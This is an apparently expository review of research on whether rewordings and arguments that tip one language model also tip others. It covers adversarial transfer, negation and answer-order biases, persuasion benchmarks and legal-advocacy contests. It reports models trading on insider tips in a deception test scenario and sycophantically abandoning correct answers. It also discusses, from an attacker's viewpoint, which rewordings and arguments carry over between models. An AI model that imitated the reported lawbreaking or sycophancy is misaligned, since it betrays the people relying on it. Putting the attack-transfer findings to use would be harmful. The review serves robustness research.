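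A low rate may only mean that the target is hard to move. Inputs found on C itself move it by only 0.4, and A's inputs move it by 0.3, which is three quarters of what an attacker with full access to C achieved. Dividing by M(t, t) instead gives this fraction, which is more useful for judging whether a different model is good enough to practise on.

Some targets also flip easily whatever the input. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, where AI judges saw one another's verdicts, flip rates ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. When random verdicts replaced the real ones, the judges' ranking by flip rate barely changed (rank correlation 0.99). A column of high flip rates may therefore reflect the target more than the inputs. *Who Flips?* measures a matrix of this kind for arguments, but with flip rates instead of margins.

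### Why an input might transfer

One possible cause is shared training text, since models trained on similar data may respond to text in similar ways even if their internal workings differ. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and produces the output w · φ(x). A second network can use the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both equally. A change δ to the internal representation, however, has the effect w · δ in the first network and w · Qδ in the second. If Q is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to have the opposite sign from the first as the same sign.

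They found much the same in practice with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that were not used to make them, while alterations to the internal representations mostly failed to transfer. If shared text is the main cause of transfer between language models, transfer should appear even in *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. It should also increase with the overlap in training data, although outsiders can seldom measure that overlap.

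Similar preference training is another possible explanation. Developers train assistants on judgments about which answers are better, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that this may make assistants behave more alike. If so, a cue about what a good assistant would do should tip several assistants in the same direction but have little effect on the base models they were trained from.

Comparing model families is a weaker test, because models in the same family usually share training text and architecture as well as preference training. The evidence is also mixed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each item had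 a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme items. But models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

If shared internal features cause transfer, it should be strongest between models that represent text similarly. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found this pattern across 20 open models for inputs that defeat safety training. In the same study, training one model to imitate another's ordinary answers increased both similarity and transfer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, though imitation also makes the models' outward behaviour more alike.

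Moving steering vectors between models gives more direct evidence. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors moved between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families mostly behaved like the originals. Sadeghi and Becker moved vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. These had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Vectors for detecting the same concepts kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, so models seem to be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. Part of the loss may come from imperfect maps. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that shifts between concepts in one model help predict those in others.

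It is less certain how much internal structure the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. After correcting for this, they found that networks still agreed on which items are near neighbours, but much of the apparent agreement on overall structure disappeared. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement likewise fell sharply when the test required distances to match closely. Gupta and colleagues' example also shows that text can have the same effect on two models with quite different internals.

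Finally, an argument may transfer because it is good. It should then sway models from unrelated families as well as informed people, and still work when paraphrased. It should stop working if a changed fact makes it irrelevant, or if the writer keeps the style but removes the reason. A tipping input that depends on particular words should lose its effect when faithfully paraphrased, but keep it when the facts no longer support the conclusion.

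## Does a rewording that tips one model tip others?

Studies of rewording usually measure how much each model's answers change, but seldom whether the same rewording shifts several models in the same direction. The few results that show direction are mixed. Models from four developers broke the law more often in one published scenario than in paraphrases of it, but adding "not" to a question shifted the answers of American and Chinese models in opposite directions on average.

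### One scenario in 36 rewordings

In a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn released in November 2023, a language model acts as a trading agent for a company in financial trouble. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone found out they had used it. The model can buy the stock, which would be insider trading, or hold back.

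*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), a study for the Aithos Foundation, tested seven models on this scenario and 36 rewordings of it, in nine sets of four. Some sets changed only a name, such as the manager's or the company's, and others changed the formatting, the phrasing or the whole text. Each model answered each wording 300 times at temperature 0.7.

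Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip whatever the wording. Llama-3.3-70B's violation rate varied by 88.7 percentage points between the wordings that produced the most and fewest violations. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 varied by at least 70 points, and Qwen3-235B was also inconsistent. Sampling noise can't explain these ranges. If the true rate were 50% for every wording, the highest and lowest of 37 results would typically be about 12 points apart.

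Changing nothing but the company's name had a large effect on Llama:

| Company | Violation rate | Push, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% | – |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | +0.8 |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | −1.1 |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | −1.5 |

Names may still influence the Claude and GPT models despite these results. A model that breaks the law once in a thousand runs would do so about twice in a thousand after a push of 0.8, and 300 runs would probably miss the difference. The decision was not close enough in these models for any of the 36 rewordings to tip it.

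Among the four models that broke the law, changes of phrasing and grammar had the largest average effect, and phrasing and formatting each had a significant effect on all four. Only Llama and DeepSeek responded significantly to all nine sets. But the measure of effect size, Cramér's V, has no sign, so the same phrase or name could raise violations in one model and lower them in another. DeepSeek, too, responded to names, but Henselmans and Prinzhorn don't report whether Phoenix also made it more likely to break the law. They have released their full results, so other researchers could compare how the 36 rewordings rank on each model.

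It may also be reasonable for a model to respond to some changes in phrasing. In the one published excerpt, a colleague who promises that the stock will "skyrocket" becomes one who thinks it "should jump significantly". The new wording is slightly less tempting, so a model that weighs gains against risks would have some reason to trade less often.

### Memorised text or a shared cue?

All four models broke the law more often on the original text than on average across the wordings. This is the study's best evidence of transfer, because it concerns one particular text and a known direction. The result surprised Henselmans and Prinzhorn, who had thought safety training might make models more careful with a well-known test. They suggested that the original might contain cues that people overlook but several models respond to, or that the models might have learned from their training data to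 imitate GPT-4's misbehaviour in the same scenario.

Selection could also have played a part. GPT-4 often traded on the tip in the original research, so the text was already known to work on one model. Paraphrases of an unusually effective text will tend to be weaker, whether or not a model has memorised the original.

Two months later, Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, followed this up. They wrote 200 new variants of the scenario, 50 in each of four groups: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model answered each variant 100 times. The full write-up, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes the results for eight models:

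- Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the law.
- Llama 2 did so more often as the text got longer, and the original didn't stand out from other texts of its length.
- Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 and Claude Haiku 3 had their highest rates on the original and on variants of similar length.
- Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs on the original and at similar rates on variants of similar length, but almost never on much shorter or much longer ones.
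- Llama 3.3 exceeded 85% on the original and stayed close to zero on much shorter variants. Its rates on the rest were high but erratic.

Libert and Henselmans suspect that exposure to the published text made Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 worse, since both models' training data extends past its publication. The evidence for this is weak. Claude Haiku 3 also peaked near the original, although its training data apparently ends before the scenario came out. They attribute its peak to the text's combination of length, structure and framing, which could also explain the newer models' results. If memorisation were the cause, the exact wording should have the strongest effect, but Qwen 3 did about as badly on paraphrases of similar length. Only Llama 3.3 fits the memorisation account well. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a shorter version of the study, describes the cause as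 an open question and notes that Scheurer and colleagues had included a canary string, a marker meant to help developers keep a text out of training data.

A fairer test would need a second, unpublished scenario of the same design. If models also peaked on the first version of that scenario, memorisation couldn't be the reason. Length is also a confounder, because a much shorter variant has to leave something out, and Scheurer and colleagues found that models' willingness to trade depended on details such as the pressure to perform and the risk of getting caught.

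Six of the eight models, from four developers, were at their worst on or near the same text. They seem to share a response to something broad, such as length or amount of detail. This would somewhat help an attacker who can practise only on a different model, but it falls well short of a sentence that works on every model.

### When "not" pushes models apart

Negation makes it easier to compare directions because the consistent answer is known in advance. A model that agrees someone should do something ought to disagree that they should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used this to audit 16 models on 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. They asked each model to agree or disagree with four framings of each dilemma, 30 times per framing.

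The table gives the share of answers that count as endorsing the action. Disagreeing with "should not" counts as an endorsement.

| Framing | Four small open models | Eight US models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should reach the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not reach the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

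The 76-point swing in the small models, from 24% to 100%, compares the first framing with the last, which also adds a goal and a condition. Simple negation accounts for 53 of those points. In the raw answers, the models agreed with "should" 24% of the time, with "should not" 23% of the time, and never with the last framing. A model that mostly answers "disagree" to everything would produce these numbers, so even the 53-point swing doesn't show that the models' positions changed.

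Human coders who read 198 of the responses found signs of this. Of the 102 responses counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, usually because the model's reasoning opposed the action. In the small models, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision in almost a third of the coded responses. From the coders' labels, Elkins and Chun estimated genuine endorsement across all the models at 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the last framing. These swings are much smaller, and simple negation now lowers endorsement a little.

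Agreement between pairs of models fell from 73% on "should" to 59% on "should not". Some of that fall would have happened even if negation had pushed every model the same way, because chance agreement drops as endorsement rates approach 50%. Two models that each endorse an action at random 28% of the time, roughly the average for "should", agree on 60% of cases. At 42%, roughly the average for "should not", they agree on 51%.

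It didn't push them the same way, though. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, the US models endorsed firing 50% of the time and the Chinese models 48%. With "should not", the US models rose to 88% and the Chinese models fell to 25%, pushes of about +2.0 and −1.0. Both groups started near an even split, so a difference in how close the call was probably doesn't explain this, though a group average of 50% can hide models that consistently give opposite answers. In the robbery dilemma both groups moved up, but the US models went from 40% to 98% and the Chinese models only from 25% to 41%. In medical dilemmas, the rate for commercial models fell from 41% to 7%.

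With all the dilemmas combined, the two negated framings raised endorsement by 17 points in the US models (95% interval 11 to 23) and lowered it by 6 points in the Chinese models (95% interval −17 to 4). The two groups clearly differ, although the effect in the Chinese models could go in either direction. The reason for the difference is unclear because the groups also differ in size and in how people access the models.

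### Order, word or verdict

If the small models just leaned toward the word "disagree", their responses to negation may be weak evidence about their moral views. A dispute over a related effect concerns the same issue. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show stronger cognitive biases than people do on matched moral dilemmas, including a "yes–no bias" that their human comparison group didn't show. The models' verdicts shifted with features of a yes/no question that should make no difference, and averaging over hundreds of answers per dilemma didn't remove the shift.

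Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, accepts that finding but objects to reading it as a fact about moral judgment. When a question ends with "answer yes or no", a model that keeps choosing "no" could be favoring the last option printed, the word "no" itself, or a negative answer. Repeating the question can't separate these explanations because all three predict "no".

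Huang separates them with *crossed symmetrization*, which means reversing every irrelevant feature of a question and trying all the combinations. The question asks whether the model approves or whether it opposes, and prints either "yes" or "no" first. Let y be the share of yes answers rescaled to run from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes). If the influences add up,

y = ±a + w ± r

Here a is the model's stance, which is added when the question says "approve" and subtracted when it says "oppose". The pull toward the word "yes" is w, which is always added. The pull toward the first option is r, which is added when "yes" comes first and subtracted when it comes second. Averaging over all four combinations of verb and order cancels a and r and leaves w. Averaging over the two verbs with "yes" first leaves w + r, the apparent yes–no bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, this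 bias was −0.32, with −0.14 from the word and −0.18 from the order. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −0.86, with −0.53 from the word and −0.33 from the order. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had almost no apparent bias.

Labeling the answers A and B instead of "yes" and "no" separates a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict. With these labels, the bias toward a negative answer was close to zero in all seven configurations of the leading models, although the estimates for Haiku were imprecise. Two small open models behaved differently, and one of them, Nemotron, still leaned toward the affirmative answer.

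Huang also asked for ratings instead of verdicts, varying the scale, its direction and the wording of the question. The leading models' ratings of a dilemma typically varied by only 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang concludes that the instability arises when a model has to turn its view into a yes or a no. This is persuasive for leading models and for changes to the question, but it can't be extended to changes in the case, because Huang kept the text of the 20 dilemmas fixed. The insider-trading study instead reworded the case, and Llama's response to a company name there had nothing to do with how the answers were printed.

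### Does the distinction matter to an attacker?

An applicant who needs approval benefits equally whether the model changes its moral view or only shifts toward a particular word. The shift matters most in close calls, because Huang's fitted model uses the same log-odds formula, with a fixed push. Suppose Claude Sonnet rates an action slightly favourably, at +0.1. On Huang's estimates, and assuming that the effects of word and order add up, it would say no about 70% of the time when asked whether it approves and almost 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes. The choice of verb would therefore largely decide the outcome, since the first "no" counts against the action and the second counts in its favour.

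In many systems, the operator words the question put to the model. A loan applicant writes the application but normally doesn't choose the question's verb, the order of the answers or the labels. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice does word the question, and can get a convenient answer without meaning to.

Sonnet and Haiku leaned toward the last option when the answers were yes and no, while GPT-5.5 hardly leaned at all, so an attacker who practised on GPT-5.5 would learn little about the other two, and vice versa. Sonnet's lean switched to the first option when the labels were plus and minus signs, so a lean doesn't carry over reliably between formats even on the same model. Models also favoured different words. The small Qwen model had almost no bias toward the English "no" but a strong bias toward "nein" and its Chinese equivalent, while Nemotron favoured "no" in English and "oui" in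 French. When Huang had the models choose directly between two courses of action, without yes/no labels, the bias was below 0.1 in every model.

### Why small edits look harmless in one study and decisive in another

For most models, small edits to Reddit posts flipped verdicts only slightly more often than chance did, whereas replacing a company's name shifted Llama's results by up to 45 points. The size of the edits doesn't explain the difference, because each surface edit in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* changed a single sentence or detail, and replacing a company's name is no bigger a change.

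How close the cases were explains more. Most of the Reddit posts were fairly clear cases for the models, while the insider-trading scenario was near a tie for Llama. Suppose a model gives one verdict on a post 98% of the time. Two identical requests will then get different verdicts about 4% of the time. An edit with a push of 1.5, as large as the biggest in the table of company names, would raise that to 10% if it pushed against the usual verdict and lower it to about 2% if it pushed toward it. A study that averaged over edits in both directions would find a flip rate of about 6%, only two points above the rate for identical requests. The push wouldn't show up on evenly split posts either, because their verdicts flip half the time with or without the edit. An average flip rate can therefore be close to the rate for identical requests even when individual edits have strong effects.

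The Reddit study reports an average over thousands of posts, whereas Henselmans and Prinzhorn report the gap between the best and worst wordings of a single scenario, which tends to grow as researchers try more wordings. An operator who wants to know how often ordinary variation changes a decision needs the average, while an attacker is looking for the extreme.

Three of the four models turned against the narrator of a Reddit post about a girlfriend's caffeine habit after a sentence denying wrongdoing was added. This is weak evidence that one rewording can tip several models, because the researchers picked the post as an example and had only one verdict per model on the altered version. If each model had been equally likely to rule for or against the narrator, and all four had first cleared the narrator, asking again without changing the post would have turned at least three against the narrator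 31% of the time. Such denials had only a small average effect across all posts, so this case probably exaggerates a real tendency. Repeating both versions of the post, say 50 times on each model, would show how much the added sentence contributed.

### Steady when repeated, unsteady when reworded

If rewordings transferred mainly within a model family, models from the same developer should be about equally easy to tip. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) appears to support this. In the study, 15 models from six families answered a standard psychological questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters. Each model answered each of the 30 questions ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. Family accounted for about 96% of the variation in the paper's measure of *moral robustness*, and the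 Claude models scored far higher than the rest.

Moral robustness in this sense is one divided by the average standard deviation of a model's answers when the same character is asked the same question repeatedly. It therefore measures how little the answers vary by chance, not how they respond to rewording. The standard deviation was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the least robust models. Part of that gap comes from the low temperature of 0.1. A model that picks one of two neighbouring ratings 71% of the time at temperature 1 will pick it almost always at 0.1, while one that picks it 52% of the time will do so only 73% of the time. The two models' standard deviations are similar at temperature 1 but differ about fortyfold at 0.1.

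*Moral susceptibility*, or how much a model's answers change from one character to another, is the measure closer to transfer. The most susceptible model scored only 1.6 times as high as the least. Model family accounted for 54% of the variation, but with 15 models in six families, chance alone would account for about 36% on average, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Costa and colleagues infer that later training determines robustness and that susceptibility comes from the initial training on text, which is broadly similar across developers. That would fit the idea that shared text causes transfer, but comparing families can't isolate the effect of one stage of training. Assigning a character is also a much bigger change than rewording a question, since a devout villager and a cynical trader ought to give different answers about loyalty and purity.

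The Claude models were steady under repetition but still sensitive to framing. For each dilemma, Elkins and Chun measured the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement across framings. The gap averaged 71 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the fourth-largest gap among the 16 models, and 42 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It averaged only about 20 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, whose predecessors were among the least steady under repetition. Models from the same developer also differed, with GPT-5.2's gap twice as large as GPT-5.1's.

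Huang found the same difference between repeating and rewording a question within individual models. In the configurations that gave usable answers, 82% to 92% of the question forms got the same verdict on every repeat. Yet for 15% to 50% of the dilemmas, at least two logically equivalent forms got opposite majority verdicts. A decision can therefore look clear when one wording is repeated and still be easy to tip with another. On such a model, an attacker gains much more from rewording the question than from asking it again.

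## Does an argument that persuades one model persuade others?

Whether an argument works depends mostly on which model reads it. Some models change their answer in response to almost any argument and others to few, whoever wrote it. But on close legal calls, models from several developers tend to favour the same advocate, so some persuasive qualities seem to transfer, while others help with one model and hurt with another.

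### Arguments for wrong answers

The largest test of this is *Who Flips?*, which used 2,052 multiple-choice questions, 36 from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test. The researchers told a model to argue for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences, without hedging. In a new session, a model first answered the question normally. If its answer was right, it read the argument and answered again. Any change away from the right answer counted as a flip.

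When models read their own arguments without being told the arguments were theirs, flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusing to write wrong arguments did not indicate resistance to them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41% of the time, more than any other model, while GPT-5.1 almost never refused and flipped on only 23% of challenges. All seven models ran at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off, so their flip rates might be higher or lower with reasoning on.

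The researchers then showed each model the ten-sentence arguments that the other six had written. The table gives the flip rates, and its last column shows the results for MAXFLIP, a set of specially selected arguments.

| Model challenged | Its own arguments | Other models' arguments | MAXFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9% | 61.7% | 84.0% |
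| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 48.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.3% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.7% | 18.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.7% | 13.6% | 28.1% |
| Mean | 50.2% | 48.6% | 61.5% |

The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, the model that wrote the argument for 12.0%, and the subject for 9.3%. On average, other models' arguments worked about as well as a model's own. An attacker can therefore write an argument without access to the target model, but can't expect one that flips Llama to also flip GPT-5.1.

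Some of the differences between targets may have little to do with the arguments. The challenge said that the reasoning supported another choice, which suggests that the first answer was wrong, and the researchers ran no control with an empty or irrelevant argument. A single sentence flipped Llama-3.1-8B as often as ten did, so the model may have been responding to that suggestion rather than to the argument.

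### Do the steadiest models argue best?

The three models that flipped least, GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B, also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. Arguments from each of them flipped the other models at least 57% of the time on average, compared with 24% for arguments from Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of that gap arises because each model's average leaves out its effect on itself. GPT-5.1's average therefore omits one of the hardest targets, and Llama's omits the easiest. If all seven models had argued equally well, GPT-5.1 would have averaged about 54% and Llama about 40%. The steady models beat their expected averages by about three points or more, while Llama fell 16 points short, so the better-supported finding is that the weakest model argued badly.

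The researchers also report that a target's flip rate varied by at most 10 points between writers. Llama's 24% average conflicts with this, because it would have been above 30% if that limit held. The writer may therefore matter more than the researchers report.

### What MAXFLIP shows about new models

For each question, MAXFLIP contains the ten-sentence argument that flipped the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of these arguments and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3.7%. The MAXFLIP arguments raised flip rates by 11.3 points on average compared with each model's own arguments, and by 23.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

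The researchers measured these gains on the same seven models they had used to choose the arguments, and they didn't test the set on any others. Selection can produce a large gain even when no argument is better than any other. With seven writers and three wrong options, a question has up to 21 arguments. If each argument independently had a 50% chance of flipping each model, an average argument would flip 3.5 of the seven models, but the best of the 21 would flip about 5.9. The flip rate would appear to rise from 50% to 84%, but the chosen argument would still have only a 50% chance of flipping an eighth model.

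Real flips aren't independent in this way, because on many questions either every argument flips the model or none does. This reduces the gain that luck could produce, but selection could still account for all 11.3 points. Some of the gain may also come from the choice of wrong option, since the comparison figures average over all three wrong options, whereas MAXFLIP keeps only one per question, presumably often the most plausible.

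The results are more informative as an upper limit. Because the researchers chose the arguments after seeing how well they worked, 61.5% is roughly the best average flip rate that one argument per question from this pool could achieve against these seven models. Even with these arguments, GPT-5.1 flipped only 23.6% of the time, not significantly more than with its own arguments. The researchers have released their records, so anyone could choose the arguments using six models and test them on the seventh.

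### From right answers to close calls

Every question in this study has a right answer, and the models had already given it. But how often they flipped depended heavily on the subject. The average flip rate across the seven models was 80.8% for moral disputes, 74.7% for professional law and 20.9% for elementary mathematics.

At least two things could explain why models flipped more often in ethics and law than in mathematics. They may have been less sure of their answers in ethics and law, so an equally strong argument changed those answers more often. Or it may be easier to write a convincing case for a wrong answer in those subjects, where the reader can't check it by calculation. Models were also more willing to write the wrong argument in subjects with high flip rates, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Either explanation suggests that close calls in ethics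 and law will be easier to tip than the mathematics figure implies, but neither shows that the same argument will tip different models.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) examines contested questions that call for more than one viewpoint. Showing a model arguments for only one side steered its answer towards that side, whichever side that was and however the question was asked.

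### Rival advocates in split court cases

Suttle and Lillis tested arguments on 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of each case, they wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, and five more after reading a summary of the arguments in the real case.

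The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models, many of them the same model run with different amounts of reasoning. In each contest, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and named the winner. Each judge decided about 1,200 contests.

If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability for that pair as

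p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Each advocate argues a randomly chosen side, so differences in the strength of the cases should even out. When the advocates swap sides, a party's chance of winning changes by twice the score (2p₂) on average.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Chance alone would produce about 0.04, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead and each pair met only about 100 times. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. Swapping those two advocates would therefore change a party's chance of winning by 26 to 81 percentage points, with the law and facts unchanged.

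Judges from several developers consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate. This is the best evidence that persuasiveness transfers between judges on close legal calls, but it is about an advocate's average success rather than particular arguments. Every judge saw the same contests and the data are public, so someone should be able to check whether the arguments that won before one judge also won before the others.

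Depending on the configuration, the model judges significantly favoured one side in 6 to 14 of the 15 cases, regardless of which advocates were arguing. Many of these cases were close for the human judges but not for the models.

### Legal content or good writing?

An advocate might win by finding a better legal point or by putting the same point better. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, and showed only one side the real lawyers' arguments. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own. The researchers report a p-value of 0.004 for all eight results favoring the same side, but this assumes the results are independent. The evidence is weaker if the four judges read the same arguments, as they did in the main experiment.

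GPT-4o gained more from the real arguments than GPT-5.1 did, as one would expect if GPT-4o had been missing good points. But giving the real arguments to every advocate didn't significantly reduce the stronger advocates' advantage with any judge. Legal content appears to explain some of an advocate's success, but probably only a small part.

Suttle and Lillis also found that most judges were more persuadable on the American cases than on the Irish ones. They suggest that models know more American law and so write or recognise better legal arguments in those cases, which would again point to the content of the arguments. With only five cases from each country, the difference could equally come from the cases themselves.

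If these arguments transfer because they are good, they should persuade informed people too. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. The models had ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest and GPT-4o's lowest. Both graduates also ranked GPT-5.1's highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o's lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.116), so their judgments are a weak standard of argument quality. Still, something in GPT-4o's arguments seems to make them less persuasive to the models, and neither graduate found it especially weak.

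### What persuades one judge can put off another

Making more points helped advocates before some judges and hurt them before others. The advocate who made more points won 55% to 59% of contests before the four Qwen configurations but 43% to 45% before Gemini 3 Pro. An advocate who practised on Qwen might learn to add points and do worse before Gemini.

The number of points may not be the cause, however. Claude wrote the most points per argument and Gemini the fewest, so the Gemini judge might have been responding to something else in Gemini's style. The counts are also rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them after two research assistants had counted the points in 50 arguments and agreed on the count for only one.

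The judges also responded differently to arguments that opened with precedent. These arguments generally did better than those that opened with the text of the law, but they did significantly worse with both settings of Gemini 3 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.1. Advocates can cite a strong precedent only when one exists, so the success of these arguments may reflect the strength of the case. That doesn't explain why the judges disagreed, since they all saw the same contests, but they may have disagreed about the cases rather than about precedent itself.

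*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports a similar difference on a controversial claim. Every persuasion tactic the researchers tried made a GPT model and a Mistral model more likely to keep a changed stance through eight unrelated exchanges. A Llama model kept its changed stance most often when the researchers used no tactic.

### Arguing before or after the model decides

A low persuadability score can mean that a judge's decisions are stable, or that they don't reflect the difference between strong and weak arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of all 20 configurations, but 58% of its decisions changed when Suttle and Lillis repeated the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order.

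In another trial, the judges first decided each case without arguments, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the losing side, either in a new session or as a reply to their decision. The table shows how often seven of the configurations changed their decisions. The noise floor is a range because it is estimated from how often each judge gave its more common answer without arguments.

| Judge | Noise floor | Order reversed | Argument in a new session | Argument as a reply |
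|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 8–15% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 7–13% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 3–6% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 12–21% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 6–11% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12–21% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 28–40% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

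Suttle and Lillis conclude that argument order affects all of their models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers changed no more often than they might have if the question were simply repeated. Claude's rate of change, 18%, is well above its noise floor, though adding two opposing arguments may itself make a case closer. Of the 20 configurations, two significantly favoured the first argument and five the second.

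As in *Who Flips?*, the results depended heavily on the target model. Arguments by the same advocate reversed 93% of Qwen3-32B's decisions, but reversed Gemini 3.1 Pro's no more often than expected by chance. Advocacy may still sway Gemini 3.1 Pro in other settings, since its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, sided with the stronger advocate in about two thirds or more of the most unequal contests in the main experiment.

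The setting also affected models in opposite ways. DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B gave way less often when they could see their earlier decision, while all four Claude configurations gave way more often, by 31 to 59 points. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user, who in that setting is visibly arguing against the model's answer. An attacker who learned from DeepSeek to present the argument before the model decides would be using the wrong approach on Claude.

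In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found an equally sharp contrast within one model. They chose the 1,000 Reddit dilemmas on which human commenters disagreed most and had pairs of models exchange verdicts and explanations for up to four rounds. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in about 1% of its disagreements with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its first verdict in 89%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict in 83% of its disagreements with GPT-4.1.

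GPT-4.1 seemed immovable only after it had given a verdict. When it answered second and could see Claude's verdict, the two agreed immediately on nearly 90% of the dilemmas, compared with 66% when they answered independently. When Claude answered second, they agreed immediately on only about 40%, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict may have pushed Claude away from it. Each verdict came with an explanation, so it is impossible to tell how much of this was persuasion and how much was going along with a peer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once, so their results include some changes that would have occurred without any debate.

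### When is it a flaw to be persuaded?

Every flip in *Who Flips?* was a mistake, because the model gave up a right answer. But the study can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, since a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The researchers also didn't test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) looked at changes of judgment in both directions, from false to true and from true to false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific topic, and a judge chose between the statements before and after the debate. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single advocate argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one, their accuracy stayed at about 50%.

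Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). Counting changed answers would not have revealed this difference. A developer who trained a model to resist challenges and checked only that it changed its mind less often would likewise not know whether its accuracy had improved.

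A close call has no right answer to check against, but researchers can still examine what caused a decision to change. A model or a person is *persuadable* if relevant reasons can change their decision, *manipulable* if things that are not reasons can, and may be both. A judge who rules differently after learning of a binding precedent is persuadable. If the ruling also depends on which party argued first, the judge is manipulable too.

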